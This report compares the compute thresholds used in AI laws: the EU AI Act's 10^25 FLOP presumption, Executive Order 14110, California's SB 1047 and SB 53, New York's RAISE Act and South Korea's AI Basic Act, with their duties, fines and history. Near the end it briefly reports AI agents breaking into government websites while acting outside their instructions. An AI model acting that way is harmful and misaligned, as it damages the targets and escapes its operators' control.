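The White House published its figure on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on theirs on 8 December, less than six weeks later. At both dates, the largest publicly known training run was for OpenAI's GPT-4. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the American cutoff of 10^26 FLOP at roughly five times GPT-4's total, so GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU cutoff. The EU rule would therefore cover the best model already on sale, while the American rule would cover nothing until somebody trained a model with much more compute.

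### How 10^25 entered the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for, so it barely covered models with no particular use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article from a research group in Grenoble written soon after the deal, describes how the rules then developed. The national governments settled their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Their text extended some requirements for high-risk uses to general-purpose AI, but a developer could escape them by ruling out such uses in its terms. The European Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, went much further. It would have required every developer of a foundation model (the usual name then for a general-purpose model) to test for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, with independent experts involved.

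Neither text set a compute threshold. The idea came up late, in the trilogue, the closed talks in which the Parliament, the national governments and the Commission settle a final text. According to the Grenoble article, the figures under discussion ran from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. At the early-2024 prices in Clark's calculation, a run of 10^21 FLOP cost between $700 and $2,100, so a threshold that low would have covered a university group's experiments. Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* had already offered the top figure, 10^26, in July 2023 as an example of a simple rule for identifying models that might be dangerous, but the EU negotiators chose a threshold ten times lower.

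The EU nearly ended up with no rules for models at all. In November 2023 Spain, which was chairing the talks for the national governments, met resistance from Germany, France and Italy. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributed this to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies. The three governments wrote a joint paper proposing codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, as Euractiv reported in *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). They wanted the law to regulate AI systems and their uses, not the underlying models. Under their plan, developers would publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

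Germany and France's main argument was that regulating general-purpose AI would put their own providers at a competitive disadvantage, as Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* recounts. These were chiefly Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which was then less than a year old. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in public that the AI Act was a product-safety law and should regulate applications. Companies building those applications would then demand safe models from their suppliers, he said, so model developers would face pressure even without direct regulation.

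The direct cost of compliance is one part of the competition argument that can be checked. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the Parliament's version, the most burdensome under consideration, would add 0.07% to 1.34% to the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society is a nonprofit that was campaigning for stricter rules, although it describes its assumptions as very conservative. Even if the true cost were three times the estimate, the top of the range would be only about 4%. But the estimate doesn't cover delay or legal uncertainty, which may worry a young company more than the cost of testing and paperwork.

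The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept separate tiers of duties but weakened them. Under the final deal, every provider of a general-purpose model has some documentation and transparency duties, and only providers of models with systemic risk have heavier ones. The deal also kept the codes of conduct as a way for providers to show that they comply.

Very few models were above the 10^25 line. The day after the deal, Fortune (2023) reported that, according to experts, only GPT-4 would meet it automatically. In *Statement AI Act Trilogue*, the German law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) counted GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two more. He thought this was too few and wanted a threshold of 10^24, which he expected to cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. All three were on the market and, in his view, already showed systemic risks. The Future Society also wanted binding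 duties to start at 10^24.

Neither Fortune nor Hacker named a European model. The agreed text suggests that the negotiators chose 10^25 to single out the most advanced models. It reserves the heavier duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which in December 2023 were GPT-4 and its closest rivals. The European Commission has since described the threshold's purpose in the same way and added that only a handful of companies develop such models. The negotiators may also have wanted to spare Mistral. The timing fits, but the drafts were confidential apart from leaks. If that was an aim, the threshold left Mistral little room. Three months after the deal, Clark guessed that the new Mistral Large had cost more than $10 million to train, which is about the cost of reaching 10^25 at the prices he used.

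### How the EU presumption works

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 threshold applies to the first condition. The Act presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that it does.

A provider can rebut the presumption, but Article 52 makes this difficult. The provider may send arguments with its notification, which must show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that presents no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the arguments if the provider can't demonstrate this, so a plausible case is not enough. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

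Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider has to base its argument on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The argument would be most promising after a wasteful training run. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and outdated methods to train a model no better than those its rivals sold two years earlier. The compute is above the cutoff, but benchmark results would show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. A company whose model scores near the top would have little evidence for such an argument.

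*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this procedure with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on "gatekeeper" platforms above certain sizes but lets them rebut the classification. Apple and Microsoft used its rebuttal procedure for iMessage, Bing, Edge and Microsoft's advertising service. The Commission investigated all four and accepted in February 2024 that none was a gatekeeper service. The Digital Markets Act also calls such outcomes exceptional, so a rebuttal can succeed despite that wording. But the Commission could judge a search engine's importance from years of market data, and it will have nothing like that for a new model.

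Below the cutoff the Commission can still designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
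- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The listed criteria have no weights or minimum scores, so the Commission has wide discretion. A designated provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

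### Duties and fines above the EU cutoff

Providers of models below 10^25 must still document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. And it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A provider can show that it complies by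 following the EU's code of practice or by other means that the Commission accepts as adequate.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where discussions are not enough. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice.

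The largest fine under Article 101 is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to the model. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must let the provider respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

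### 10^26 in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the higher cutoff for a much lighter duty. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations had to tell the federal government about its current and planned training, its protections against theft of the model's parameters, and the results of its red-team tests. The order didn't require the company to make the model safer or get permission before releasing it.

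The order also set a cutoff a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The White House evidently thought that the amount of compute at which danger begins varies with the kind of model. It treated 10^26 as an interim figure, to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions.

Under a separate test, companies had to report any computing cluster in one data centre with fast internal networking and a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. This threshold is a speed rather than a total, and is equal to about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Because companies had to report the cluster itself, the government could learn about the hardware before anyone used it for a reportable run.

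Under the order, American cloud companies were to report foreign customers training large models if the training met both the model and cluster tests. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that the training therefore had to take place in a single data centre, on one cluster large enough to meet the cluster test. The rule would not have covered a customer who divided the work among several smaller sites, and researchers were already making that more practical.

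The Department of Commerce proposed rules for cloud companies in January 2024 and for model developers that September. Both were still proposals when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the federal threshold after less than fifteen months.

### California's first attempt and its second

By then California had already tried to put the same number into law through SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The version that the legislature passed required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, calculated at market prices for cloud computing, although Harned describes the cutoff as one or the other.

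The difference between "or" and "and" would have grown over time. At Clark's early-2024 prices, a 10^26 run cost $69 million to $211 million, so the two tests covered roughly the same models. But at the rate of price decline that Heim and Koessler cite, a run that cost $140 million would cost less than $100 million after about a year. Under the bill as passed, a company that did the same training then would have had no duties. The cost test would have kept raising the effective compute cutoff, whereas under an "or" rule, reaching 10^26 would still have been enough for a model to be covered.

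SB 1047 would have required far more of developers than the executive order did. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo yearly independent audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules.

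Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and objected to the threshold itself in his veto message. He wrote that the bill could give the public false confidence by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Other pressures also influenced his decision, including warnings that developers would leave the state.

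Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, drops the cost test and adds a test of the developer's size. A developer with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must meet all of the law's duties.

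A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which a rule that applied only at release would not cover.

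Parts of SB 53 also apply to smaller companies that train above 10^26. They must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger), and they must not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to publish or report.

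The revenue test addresses the concern about burdening small companies but not Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because a company's revenue is no better a guide to a model's danger than the cost of training it. He more likely changed his mind because of the duties SB 53 imposes. The law requires a company to disclose its safety practices and keep its own promises, and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

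### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way within a year. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, which would have included many of the distilled models that a cutoff on training compute misses. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

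Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The amended law keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost test with California's revenue test of $500 million, and the ban on risky releases with disclosure duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure that uses 10^26.

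Congress could override, or pre-empt, all of these state laws with a federal one, and opponents of state AI rules have tried to get it to do so. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and the Department of Commerce to identify burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a statute that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

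### Why the numbers differ

The gap is best explained by whether each threshold covers existing models or only future ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* distinguishes proposals that set the cutoff at the level of current leading models, as the EU rule does, from those that set it above any model yet deployed, as Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 do. The paper's case for the higher figure is that it focuses on future systems, which might pose catastrophic risks. This explanation of the gap matches the purpose stated in the EU's agreed text. For the United States, it is a convincing but later interpretation, because the order gave no reason for choosing 10^26.

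The two thresholds also differ in legal effect. In the EU, the number shifts the burden of proof, and the Commission can correct it in either direction by accepting a rebuttal or designating a model below the line. Under SB 53, the number is a firm condition. A developer above 10^26 can't avoid the law by showing that its model is harmless, and no state agency can apply the law to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25. A lower cutoff is easier to justify when mistakes can be corrected afterwards, since the developer of a harmless model can rebut the presumption. That is a good argument for pairing a presumption with 10^25, but nobody seems to have made it during the negotiations. The Grenoble article suggests instead that the right of rebuttal was included because so little was known about the systemic risks of highly capable models.

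Under the first-filter argument, lighter duties should go with a lower threshold, so the US cutoff should, if anything, have been the lower one. Executive Order 14110 required developers only to report information, yet its cutoff was ten times the EU's. Developers above the EU threshold must test their models and reduce risks, and could be fined hundreds of millions of euros. The EU also has no revenue test, so a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 has the same Article 55 duties as Google.

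Clark noted in March 2024 that governments would need staff able to interpret test results for every model above their thresholds. Very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. His point about the consequences of each number is sound, but it is weak evidence of why lawmakers chose them. The executive order created no programme for testing every model above 10^26, so staffing can hardly have forced its cutoff upwards. EU lawmakers chose the lower number even though staffing was a real constraint there.

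The state laws use 10^26 largely because they copied it from the executive order. SB 1047 repeated the order's figures for models and, as Harned notes, its figures for cluster speed and networking. SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept 10^26 even after the order was revoked. In 2023 that cutoff was a line for the next generation of models, but by the time Newsom signed SB 53, Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 3 exceeded it. The cutoff had become a line for models already on the market, much as 10^25 was when the EU adopted it. South Korea also adopted 10^26 and attached further conditions to it.

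| Law | Number | Other conditions | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None; the provider can rebut, and the Commission can designate models below the line | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None for developers' reports | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
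| SB 1047 (California) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |

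## How does South Korea's AI Basic Act use the higher cutoff?

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, mainly as a law to promote the industry. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), Kim Kyeong-man, head of the AI policy office at MSIT, told reporters that over 80% of its provisions serve that purpose. They include measures on research funding, training data, data centres and help for start-ups.

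The Act also gives companies three sets of duties. Article 31 covers transparency, Article 32 covers safety, and Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact AI" (official list of articles, Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Only Article 32 depends on training compute. MSIT estimates that about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies fall under the Act in some way, according to the broadcaster SBS. But the compute condition alone keeps nearly all of them out of Article 32.

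### From the Act to the guideline

Article 32 lists the duties but leaves the details to lower-level texts.

| Text | What it settles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 32 | The safety duties | Binding since 22 January 2026 |
| Enforcement Decree | Which AI the duties apply to, including the figure of 10^26 | Binding since 22 January 2026 |
| Ministerial notice | How companies carry out the duties, count compute and report incidents | Binding once issued; still a draft in August 2026 |
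| Safety guideline | How MSIT interprets the duties | Issued, but not binding |

The duties therefore took effect at least seven months before the binding instructions for carrying them out. BSA, a trade association, complains in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) that the notice would add a fourth layer of rules without explaining how it relates to the existing guideline. That criticism of the drafting is fair, but without the notice companies would have only a non-binding guideline. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer who advises on AI, still considers MSIT's decree and guidelines the best available evidence of how the law will work, as he explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

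### Three conditions that must all hold

Under the decree, Article 32 applies to an AI system only if it meets three conditions, which ZDNet Korea set out in November 2026:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Many summaries mention only the first of the three conditions, the compute cutoff. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes any system trained with at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance AI", the usual name for systems under Article 32. BSA lists all three at the start of its submission but later treats any AI above 10^26 FLOP as covered.

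MSIT changed the second and third conditions while drafting the decree. The September 2025 draft combined the compute figure with criteria that the minister would announce separately, based on the state of AI technology and the degree of risk, according to the law firm Lee & Ko in Chambers (2025). The final decree lists the conditions itself, so companies can find them in one place.

The meaning of "most advanced technology" is unclear. If it refers to the methods a developer uses, almost every large language model meets the condition, because the leading companies all use similar methods. If a system must instead be among the best available, it can stop meeting the condition as rivals improve. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP might then fall outside Article 32 a year after release, although it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

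The third condition is circular. Article 32 requires a company to identify and assess its system's risks only if the system poses a risk of broad and serious effects, so the company needs at least a rough risk assessment to find out whether the requirement applies. Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as a first filter, with risk assessment after it, but the Korean decree makes part of that assessment a condition for being covered.

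The extra conditions can only reduce the number of systems covered. A harmless model above 10^26 FLOP is exempt from the duties, which addresses the industry complaint that high compute doesn't prove danger. But MSIT cannot use the conditions to cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas the European Commission can designate a model below its cutoff. An August 2026 amendment bill would let the state designate high-risk models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

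### High-impact AI is a separate category

The third condition is easy to confuse with the Act's similar definition of high-impact AI. AI counts as high-impact, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, if it could seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of ten areas. Kyunghyang Shinmun lists these as energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear power, criminal investigation, hiring, loan assessment, transport, public services and education.

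A small model trained with 10^21 FLOP could be high-impact AI if it made medical decisions without a doctor. A chatbot trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would not be high-impact AI if people used it only to draft emails, although Article 32 could still apply. If a company used the same model to drive vehicles with no human involved, Article 32 and the duties for high-impact AI could both apply. Lee (2026) points out this possible overlap in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center.

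MSIT interprets the high-impact category narrowly. Kim said it covers only systems that work without human intervention, so a hiring tool is excluded if a person makes the final decision. His example of a system that might qualify was a self-driving vehicle at level 4 or above, which can drive itself without a human ready to take over, at least under certain conditions.

An operator of high-impact AI must manage risks, prepare to explain the system's results, protect users, keep records and assign a person to supervise the system. It must also post the main points of these measures on its website, apart from trade secrets. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release with a summary of the draft, set a five-year retention period for the records.

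A company that can't tell whether its system is high-impact can ask MSIT. Under the draft decree, MSIT has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30. Companies had made only about ten requests by September 2026, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. MSIT was then revising its high-impact guidelines and hoped to finish in January 2027. Article 33 of the Act covers confirming high-impact status, but the Act has no corresponding article for the systems that Article 32 covers.

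### What a covered company must do

Under Article 32, a company with a covered system must:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, from development to operation;
- set up a risk-management system to monitor safety incidents and respond to them;
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

These duties are closer to the EU's than to California's. SB 53 mostly requires a developer to publish its safety practices and follow them, while Article 32 requires it to reduce the risks. Unlike the EU's Article 55, Article 32 doesn't list protecting the model from theft as a separate duty. The Korean report goes to the ministry, so outsiders might not see it.

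The draft notice gives these duties to developers and to firms that bring an AI into scope by modifying it. But according to BSA, it doesn't settle whether "an AI" means a model or a system built on one. Suppose a Korean bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a foreign model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, without training it further. Only the foreign developer has the duties if they apply to models, but if they apply to systems, the bank might count as the developer of a covered system, even though it knows little about how the underlying model was trained.

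BSA asks MSIT to attach the duties to models. That is the better reading of a rule based on training compute, because a model's training compute stays the same however many chatbots companies build on it. It would also avoid hundreds of risk assessments of the same model by companies that can't inspect its training. But some risks depend on the system built on the model, especially on which tools the model can use, and the model's developer may not know about those.

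The draft also requires a company to tell MSIT within 24 hours of learning of an incident, describe its initial response within seven days of that first report, and submit a final report within 15 days. The final report must cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the steps taken to remove any remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a repeat.

The first deadline is shorter than California's usual 15 days and New York's 72 hours. BSA also compares the Korean deadlines with Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which allows up to 15 days, but that article covers high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models with systemic risk fall under Article 55, which requires a report "without undue delay". That could also mean a short deadline.

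BSA has a stronger case against the definition of an incident. The draft defines a risk as the combined likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. An incident occurs when a malfunction or similar cause turns a risk into actual harm, or seriously harms public safety. Fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, equality, free expression and property. If a chatbot malfunctioned and revealed one customer's address, its operator might have to file three reports in just over two weeks.

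The definition may also leave out misuse, which is more serious. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack and the model follows its instructions correctly, there may be no malfunction. The words "or a similar cause" could cover misuse, but the quoted parts of the draft don't make this clear.

BSA wants reporting to depend on specified harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage, and the 24-hour deadline to run only from when the company confirms an incident. Specifying the harms would make the rule easier to follow. But running the deadline from confirmation would give companies a reason to delay confirming, and a 24-hour report is meant to warn the government while the facts are still uncertain.

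### Why the ministry chose 10^26

MSIT explained its choice in one sentence of a press release on 12 November 2025, when it opened the draft decree to formal public comment. In the English version, the two reasons were "overseas regulatory trends", with the American figure of 10^26 as the example, and progress in AI technology. The main text mistakenly adds "per second" to the unit, but the attached summary gives the unit correctly.

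A note in the attachment cites both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. MSIT therefore knew of both precedents and chose the higher one, but it didn't say why California's figure suited Korea better. "Overseas regulatory trends" alone can't explain the choice, because they included both numbers.

The American precedent was also weaker than the release suggests. The first draft decree, published on 8 September 2025, already contained the 10^26 cutoff. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, and neither California nor New York had enacted its current law. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 later that month, so by November the ministry could at least cite an enacted state law.

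MSIT's reference to advances in AI technology is too brief to show its reasoning. The ministry may have expected many ordinary models to pass 10^25 as training compute rose, so that only a higher cutoff would keep the rule focused on the leading ones. That concern is reasonable when the largest developers increase their training compute several times over each year. The ministry's general policy probably also influenced the choice. In the same release, it promised to focus on promoting AI and to impose only the minimum necessary requirements, and the higher of the two available cutoffs would have suited that aim however the technology developed.

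MSIT adopted the American cutoff but attached heavier duties to it than the American reporting and disclosure rules do. On the first-filter argument, heavier duties make a higher cutoff easier to defend, so in this respect Korea's combination of cutoff and duties makes more sense than the executive order's. Heavier duties also make it more important that the cutoff doesn't miss dangerous models, because MSIT can't later add models that fall below it.

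### Fines and the grace period

The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. Chambers lists three grounds for it in Article 43(1): failing to tell users in advance about the use of AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative when a foreign company is required to have one, and disobeying a corrective order.

Breaking Article 32 is not on that list. If a company skips its risk assessment, MSIT must first order it to comply, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The Korea Herald reports that the government presented this as focusing on compliance rather than punishment. Oddly, MSIT can fine a company directly for not telling users that a chatbot is AI, but not for failing to assess the risks of the powerful model behind it.

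The $20,300 fine would hardly matter to a company that can train a model above 10^26. At the early-2024 price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cover the rent of 20,000 H100 chips for about half an hour, while the whole training run would take nearly five months. In the EU, even a provider with a small turnover can face a fine of up to €15 million, more than 800 times as much.

Lee argues that 30 million won means little to most medium-sized and large companies, and recommends raising penalties in stages. A corrective order could still have some effect, since a large company may not want a public dispute with the government of a country where it does business. MSIT can also issue suspension orders, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Suspending a service could cost a company far more than the fine. But if the company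 refused to comply, the fine would be the only penalty under Article 43, so the effect of these orders depends largely on whether companies are willing to obey them.

MSIT is investigating and fining companies only in exceptional cases during a grace period that covers at least the Act's first year. Article 32 is still in force during this time, so a covered company that does nothing is breaking the law. But without an investigation, MSIT would usually have little evidence for a corrective order.

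The grace period will last until at least January 2027 under the announced minimum. Officials told reporters at the start that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. In July 2026, Lee still treated an extension as undecided and urged the government to introduce enforcement in stages instead.

The argument that Korea should wait for other countries has become weaker, because California and the EU already regulate the most powerful models. ZDNet Korea reported that vice minister Ryu Je-myung promised, after the Act took effect, that Korea would not apply any regulation before other countries did.

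### "No AI at home or abroad"

On 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, Kim told reporters that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria for the safety duties. He described the duties as advance preparation for much more powerful AI. SBS reported slightly more cautiously that "virtually" no model met the criteria. Yet Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 used several times the compute cutoff.

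Kim's statement and Epoch AI's estimate could both be true, because a system must meet all three conditions. If every model failed at least one of them, the duties would apply to nobody, even if some models were far above 10^26. The press reports of the briefing don't give a compute figure for any model or identify which condition the leading models failed.

The first possibility is that no model had reached 10^26. Ryu's social media post, which equated 10^26 with superintelligence, suggests that he believed this. Read very literally, his denial that such AI existed could still be true if a less capable model had reached 10^26, but then reaching 10^26 would not be a sign of superintelligence, as Ryu treated it.

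The compute condition can explain the statement only if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is several times too high. Outside estimates can be badly wrong, and the draft notice's exclusion for unproductive computation could lower the official total. But MSIT would need to exclude most of the training run to bring such a model below the cutoff, and it has published no such calculation.

The technology condition could exclude an older model. Grok 3 was eleven months old at the time of the briefing, and rivals had released better models since. But if the condition compares systems with one another, it can't exclude them all, because one is always the most advanced. The statement would then be true only if the best models of January 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP while older, weaker ones had used more. A better model can use less compute, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.5, but it would be surprising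 if this held for every leading developer at once.

MSIT could also compare systems with some future technology, which would fit Kim's description of the duties as preparation for much more powerful AI. No system now on the market would then meet the condition. But this reading fits poorly with the phrase "most advanced technology", which ordinarily means the best that exists now.

The risk condition gives MSIT the most room for interpretation. If it covers only catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of an AI system, the ministry could reasonably have concluded in January 2026 that no existing model qualified. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the duties were meant to address loss of control. MSIT had also interpreted similar wording in the definition of high-impact AI narrowly, so a narrow interpretation here would be consistent.

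But the condition as written is much broader. It covers fundamental rights and requires only a risk of harm. A chatbot with many millions of users could plausibly have broad and serious effects on privacy alone. To exclude every leading model, MSIT would need a stricter test than the decree's wording suggests, and its officials didn't describe one at the briefing.

A narrow reading of the risk condition is therefore the best defence of the statement, but it probably wasn't the main reason for it. Ryu's post and the reports of the briefing suggest that officials thought the industry had yet to reach 10^26, and a mistaken belief about compute explains that more simply than an unpublished theory of risk.

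The narrow reading has also become harder to defend since January. ZDNet Korea reported that OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that AI agents had broken into government websites. Such an intrusion shows an AI system acting outside its instructions against a real target, which is close to the danger Article 32 was written for, though it doesn't prove that the system threatens lives or fundamental rights on a large scale.

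MSIT does not appear to have since named a company with Article 32 duties. ZDNet Korea's mid-November 2026 account of the duties includes no example of a covered company, and neither does the August submission from BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. This evidence is indirect, but ZDNet Korea and BSA would both have had good reason to mention the first covered company.

The duties apply automatically to any company that meets the conditions, even if MSIT hasn't named it, and the ministry should find out when the company submits its results. But the ministry has ruled out every AI in the world, which gives developers an easy reason to submit nothing. Developers can also ask MSIT's help desk for advice confidentially and even anonymously, ZDNet Korea reported, so the public might never learn that a developer had doubts about its status.

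## Which developers does each cutoff catch?

One model above a compute cutoff is enough to give its developer duties, so a developer's position depends on its largest model. Let C be that model's training compute. If a legislature raised its cutoff from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and left the duties, the fines and the way of counting alone, it would release a developer exactly when:

10^25 < C < 10^26

A developer whose largest model is below 10^25 has no duties under either cutoff, and one whose largest model is above 10^26 has duties under both.

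The rest of the law has to stay fixed because the EU and Korean laws differ in much more than their compute cutoffs. A company with duties in the EU but not in Korea might be exempt because of Korea's other two conditions, regardless of how much compute it used.

A higher cutoff also reduces the duties of some developers it still covers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 2 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^26. The higher cutoff would end xAI's duties for Grok 2 but not for Grok 3.

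### What the public estimates cover

Epoch AI has the fullest public list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It searched the large developers' releases, the top of the benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 33, the latest from mid-2025. Seven American companies made 26 of them, three Chinese companies made four, France's Mistral made two, and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one.

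Epoch AI gives a training-compute figure for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those figures are above 10^26. For the other eight, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it concludes only that the total was probably above 10^25. It also found 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it can't rule out that they are above it.

When a developer publishes the parameters and tokens, or the number of chips and the length of the run, Epoch AI calculates training compute from those. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known and finds the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known totals and estimating them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a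 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

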